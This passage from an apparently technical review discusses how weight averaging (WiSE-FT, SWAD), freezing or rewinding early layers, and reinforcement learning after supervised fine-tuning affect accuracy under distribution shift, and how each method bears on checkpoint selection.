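One cause of such losses is overconfidence. If the second network in the example more than doubled all its scores, "camel" would have the highest average score. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was highly overconfident on target images, while the zero-shot network was not. Fine-tuning with methods that discourage overconfidence raised WiSE-FT's average target accuracy by about 1.9 points.

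The explanation requires the models to make different mistakes, so it gives little reason to expect averaging to help on a target like the changed card game, where more training on the old rule makes the model more likely to read a king as 10. Averaging with an earlier checkpoint would weaken that tendency but not cancel it, because the earlier checkpoint has no opposing error.

### Averaging along the run

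WiSE-FT needs a starting model that can already do the task, or at least a final layer trained for it. Averaging checkpoints from the training run avoids this requirement.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average the weights from every training iteration within a window. Source validation loss sets the window, using three numbers:

1. **Start.** Averaging begins at the first validation loss that is the lowest in a series of N_s successive losses, counting from itself.
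2. **End.** Averaging ends at the first point from which N_e successive losses all exceed r times the loss at the start.

Suppose the successive losses are 0.60, 0.48, 0.40, 0.43, 0.41, 0.45, 0.50, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60. With N_s = 3, the window opens at the third loss, 0.40, because the next two are higher. With r = 1.3, the limit is 0.52. If N_e = 6, the window closes at the eighth loss, 0.53, the first of six in a row above the limit.

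SWAD reached an average target accuracy of 66.9% on five DomainBed datasets, compared with a published 63.3% for ordinary training. But Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on the largest dataset. When they repeated ordinary training themselves, it reached 64.2%, so averaging probably accounts for about 2.7 points of the 3.6-point gain.

SWAD removes the need to pick a single checkpoint, but the engineer still has to set N_s, N_e and r. Cha and colleagues, who describe SWAD as free of model selection, chose these values by searching on source validation data, which led to a different r for one dataset.

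The averaging window also affects the result. On PACS and VLCS, SWAD's rule for choosing the window averaged 83.0% accuracy on the target. Continuing the average to the end of training gave 82.4%, and a fixed window over the last 1,000 of 5,000 iterations gave 81.7%. These differences are smaller than many selection gaps, so SWAD reduces the stopping problem without removing it. The window could still close before a late peak in target accuracy. In the household tasks that Ferraz and colleagues studied, validation loss rose long before the agents performed best.

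Arpit and colleagues did away with the window. They begin averaging near the start of fine-tuning and continue to the end:

average at step t = (θ_{t₀} + … + θ_t) / (t − t₀ + 1).

Source validation then determines which averaged checkpoint to use. On the same five datasets, target accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary training in the paper's own runs. The gain was larger for two networks pretrained on more data, from 67.7% to 71.6% and from 70.6% to 75.6%.

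Averaging also helped when the domain did not change. When training and testing both used a mix of all the Office-Home image styles, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 83.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better network overall rather than from protection against a new domain.

On TerraIncognita, averaging made target accuracy much steadier and brought its ranking of checkpoints closer to that of source validation. Part of this steadiness comes from the formula itself, because after 2,000 averaged steps, another 300 make up only 13% of the average, so neighbouring checkpoints have to be similar. If source and target accuracy both climb smoothly, their rank correlation will be high, but keeping the last checkpoint would work just as well as choosing one by source validation.

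The method makes the stopping point matter less within a run, but Arpit and colleagues found that source accuracy was still a poor guide to choosing among separate runs. They avoided that choice by combining the predictions of one averaged network from each run. This raised target accuracy from 66.5% to 68.0%, but every input has to pass through all the networks.

Cha and colleagues attribute the gains to flat regions of the training loss, while Arpit and colleagues argue that averaging weights approximates combining the predictions of many networks. Flatness alone does not seem to explain the gains. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat regions, reached 85.5% on PACS targets, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training and 87.1% for SWAD.

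### Averages in the regression example

The next table compares these methods exactly on the earlier regression runs. It gives the target error for training from t = 0 to t = 20. The halfway average combines the first and last weights with a = 0.5, as WiSE-FT does, and the running average covers the whole run.

| Target | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Halfway average | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
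| Same rule as the source | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Slowly learned feature reversed | 1.33 | 3.48 | 2.30 | 2.46 |
| Quickly learned feature irrelevant | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

When one feature is reversed, both averages remove about half of the avoidable error at the last checkpoint. Stopping at the right time would still be much better, because it separates the useful feature from the harmful one.

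When the quickly learned feature is irrelevant, the halfway average has a lower error than every checkpoint in the run. The checkpoints learn the irrelevant feature first, so none of them has much weight on the useful feature without also having weight on the irrelevant one. The halfway average halves both weights. This lowers the total error because squared error penalises one large mistake more than two small ones.

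On a target with the same rule, both averages make the model worse because its starting weights contain no information about the task. Zero-shot CLIP is a much better starting point, so averaging harms it less.

The first two rows come from the same training run, so averaging is still subject to the limit on rules that use only source data. Averaging reduces the largest possible loss but gives up some accuracy on easier targets.

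### Freezing or rewinding the early layers

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, change the training run itself. They studied image networks trained from scratch and compared each network's features for clean images with those for corrupted copies. In the shallow layers, which process the image first, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then became less similar.

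The paper tests two ways to preserve this early state. Freezing stops all updates to the shallow layers after a chosen epoch, while the deeper layers continue to learn. Rewinding saves a copy of the shallow layers early in training, restores it later and trains those layers at a much lower learning rate from then on. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and to 43.1% with rewinding.

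Yang and colleagues say they set the freezing epoch within the period when clean and corrupted images produced similar features. This requires corrupted images but no target labels. If the expected shift is blur or noise, an engineer can make those images from the source data, but a shift to a new country or drawing style would require real examples.

The exact epoch at which the shallow layers are frozen may not matter much. In a test with a smaller network, freezing them at different times between epoch 0 and epoch 40 always gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, measured directly on corrupted benchmarks, though freezing at later epochs gave slightly worse results.

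That result also raises doubt about the explanation, because freezing at epoch 0 would leave the shallow layers with their random starting weights. If this works as well as freezing a few epochs later, the benefit may come from restricting the shallow layers rather than from anything useful they learn early on.

Rewinding has three settings: when to save, when to restore and what learning rate to use for the restored layers. The time of saving had little effect on results. Restoring at epoch 20 worked best, and results dropped when restoration came after epoch 35. A learning rate of 0.1 also caused a sharp decline.

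Someone choosing methods by source validation accuracy would often reject freezing. When Yang and colleagues combined it with five common training techniques, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by 2.1 to 2.6 points with four of them and barely changed with the fifth. On real street scenes in fog, snow, rain and darkness, the average score for outlining objects rose by only 0.1 points for one network and 0.7 for another, and both networks did worse in rain.

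Freezing and rewinding require choosing a stopping point for the shallow layers instead of the whole network. The experiments suggest that this choice is easy for corrupted images, but they do not measure whether the selection gap among a run's checkpoints gets smaller. Fading features in the shallow layers also do not show that the whole network's accuracy on corrupted images peaks early.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

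After SFT, reinforcement learning can reward any correct answer, which suits problems with several solutions. In the card game, SFT penalises a valid equation that differs from the one in the training example, while reinforcement learning rewards either.

Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from many SFT checkpoints to see whether it could recover lost target accuracy. For LLaMA, it did so only from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where source accuracy was roughly 40% to 80%. They explain this range by the need for a mix of successes and failures, since the model learns little from the rewards when its answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

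Their figures for Qwen show a similar pattern, but at other levels of source accuracy. All entries are percentages.

| SFT checkpoint | Source accuracy before | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
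| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised target accuracy when started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when started from any of the eight outside that range. Each change is within the noise expected from 234 problems, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss. The best accuracy after reinforcement learning, 19.7%, only equalled that of SFT at checkpoint 100.

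An engineer could not have used source accuracy to choose the checkpoint from which to start reinforcement learning. Source accuracy was 32.1% at both checkpoint 300 and checkpoint 500, yet reinforcement learning lowered target accuracy when it started from checkpoint 300 and raised it when it started from checkpoint 500. Checkpoints 1,200 to 1,600 were within the range that worked for LLaMA but were too late for Qwen.

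Recovery also varied when Jin and colleagues followed SFT on Open-R1 with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 7B model's average on the general tests rose from 51.1 to 54.6, regaining 85% of what it had lost during SFT. The 3B model regained only 36%. For the 3B model, they also tried different SFT checkpoints, with these averages on four of the tests:

| SFT checkpoint | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
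|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| 600 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| 1,400 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| 1,800 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| 2,400 | 48.5 | 46.5 |

Reinforcement learning added the most when it started from checkpoint 600, but the best final model came from checkpoint 200, where it added almost nothing. A large recovery can mean that SFT had done more damage. None of the final models matched the 58.2 that the model scored before SFT.

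Skipping SFT did not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the 7B model's safety score from 74.5 to 6.5 after 400 steps, and its graduate-level science score from 33.9 to 15.2. In these experiments, reinforcement learning repaired some of the harm from stopping late, but the problem then became which SFT checkpoint to choose.

Fesser and colleagues report better results in biology. They started reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoints that did best in validation, and target scores generally rose. The gain was about 5 points on the DNA task and about 8 for the larger model on proteins, mostly within the first few epochs. They measured these gains from the first epoch of reinforcement learning, not from the SFT checkpoint. On the RNA task, the smaller Qwen model got worse at first, so its later improvement partly made up for that drop.

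A separate experiment divided eight epochs between SFT and reinforcement learning. Target accuracy was highest when SFT took one to three of them. On the DNA task, such a split reached about 78%, compared with about 71% for the smaller Qwen model after eight epochs of SFT alone. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixed schedules. An epoch of reinforcement learning takes much more computation than an epoch of SFT, so the mixed schedules had a computing advantage over SFT alone.

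The 78% is also above the smaller model's SFT peak in the main DNA experiment, although the two experiments appear to have used different amounts of training data. This suggests that reinforcement learning can sometimes exceed the earlier SFT peak, which it rarely did in Jin and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that reasoning about one molecular pathway is still useful for another, while practice with the old card values interferes with using the new ones.

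Fesser and colleagues' results make the choice of SFT checkpoint less worrying, because target scores could improve from starting points chosen by source validation. But the best division of epochs also depended on the target results, so an engineer without target labels would have to guess it.

Averaging may also help with choosing a checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to SFT checkpoints to combine the varied answers of early checkpoints with the higher accuracy of late ones. Reinforcement learning from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data than starting from either an early or a late checkpoint. An engineer could therefore avoid choosing between the two, but would still need to set the mixing value. All the reported tests were mathematics problems, so they don't show whether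 the averaged starting point also protects accuracy on a different domain.
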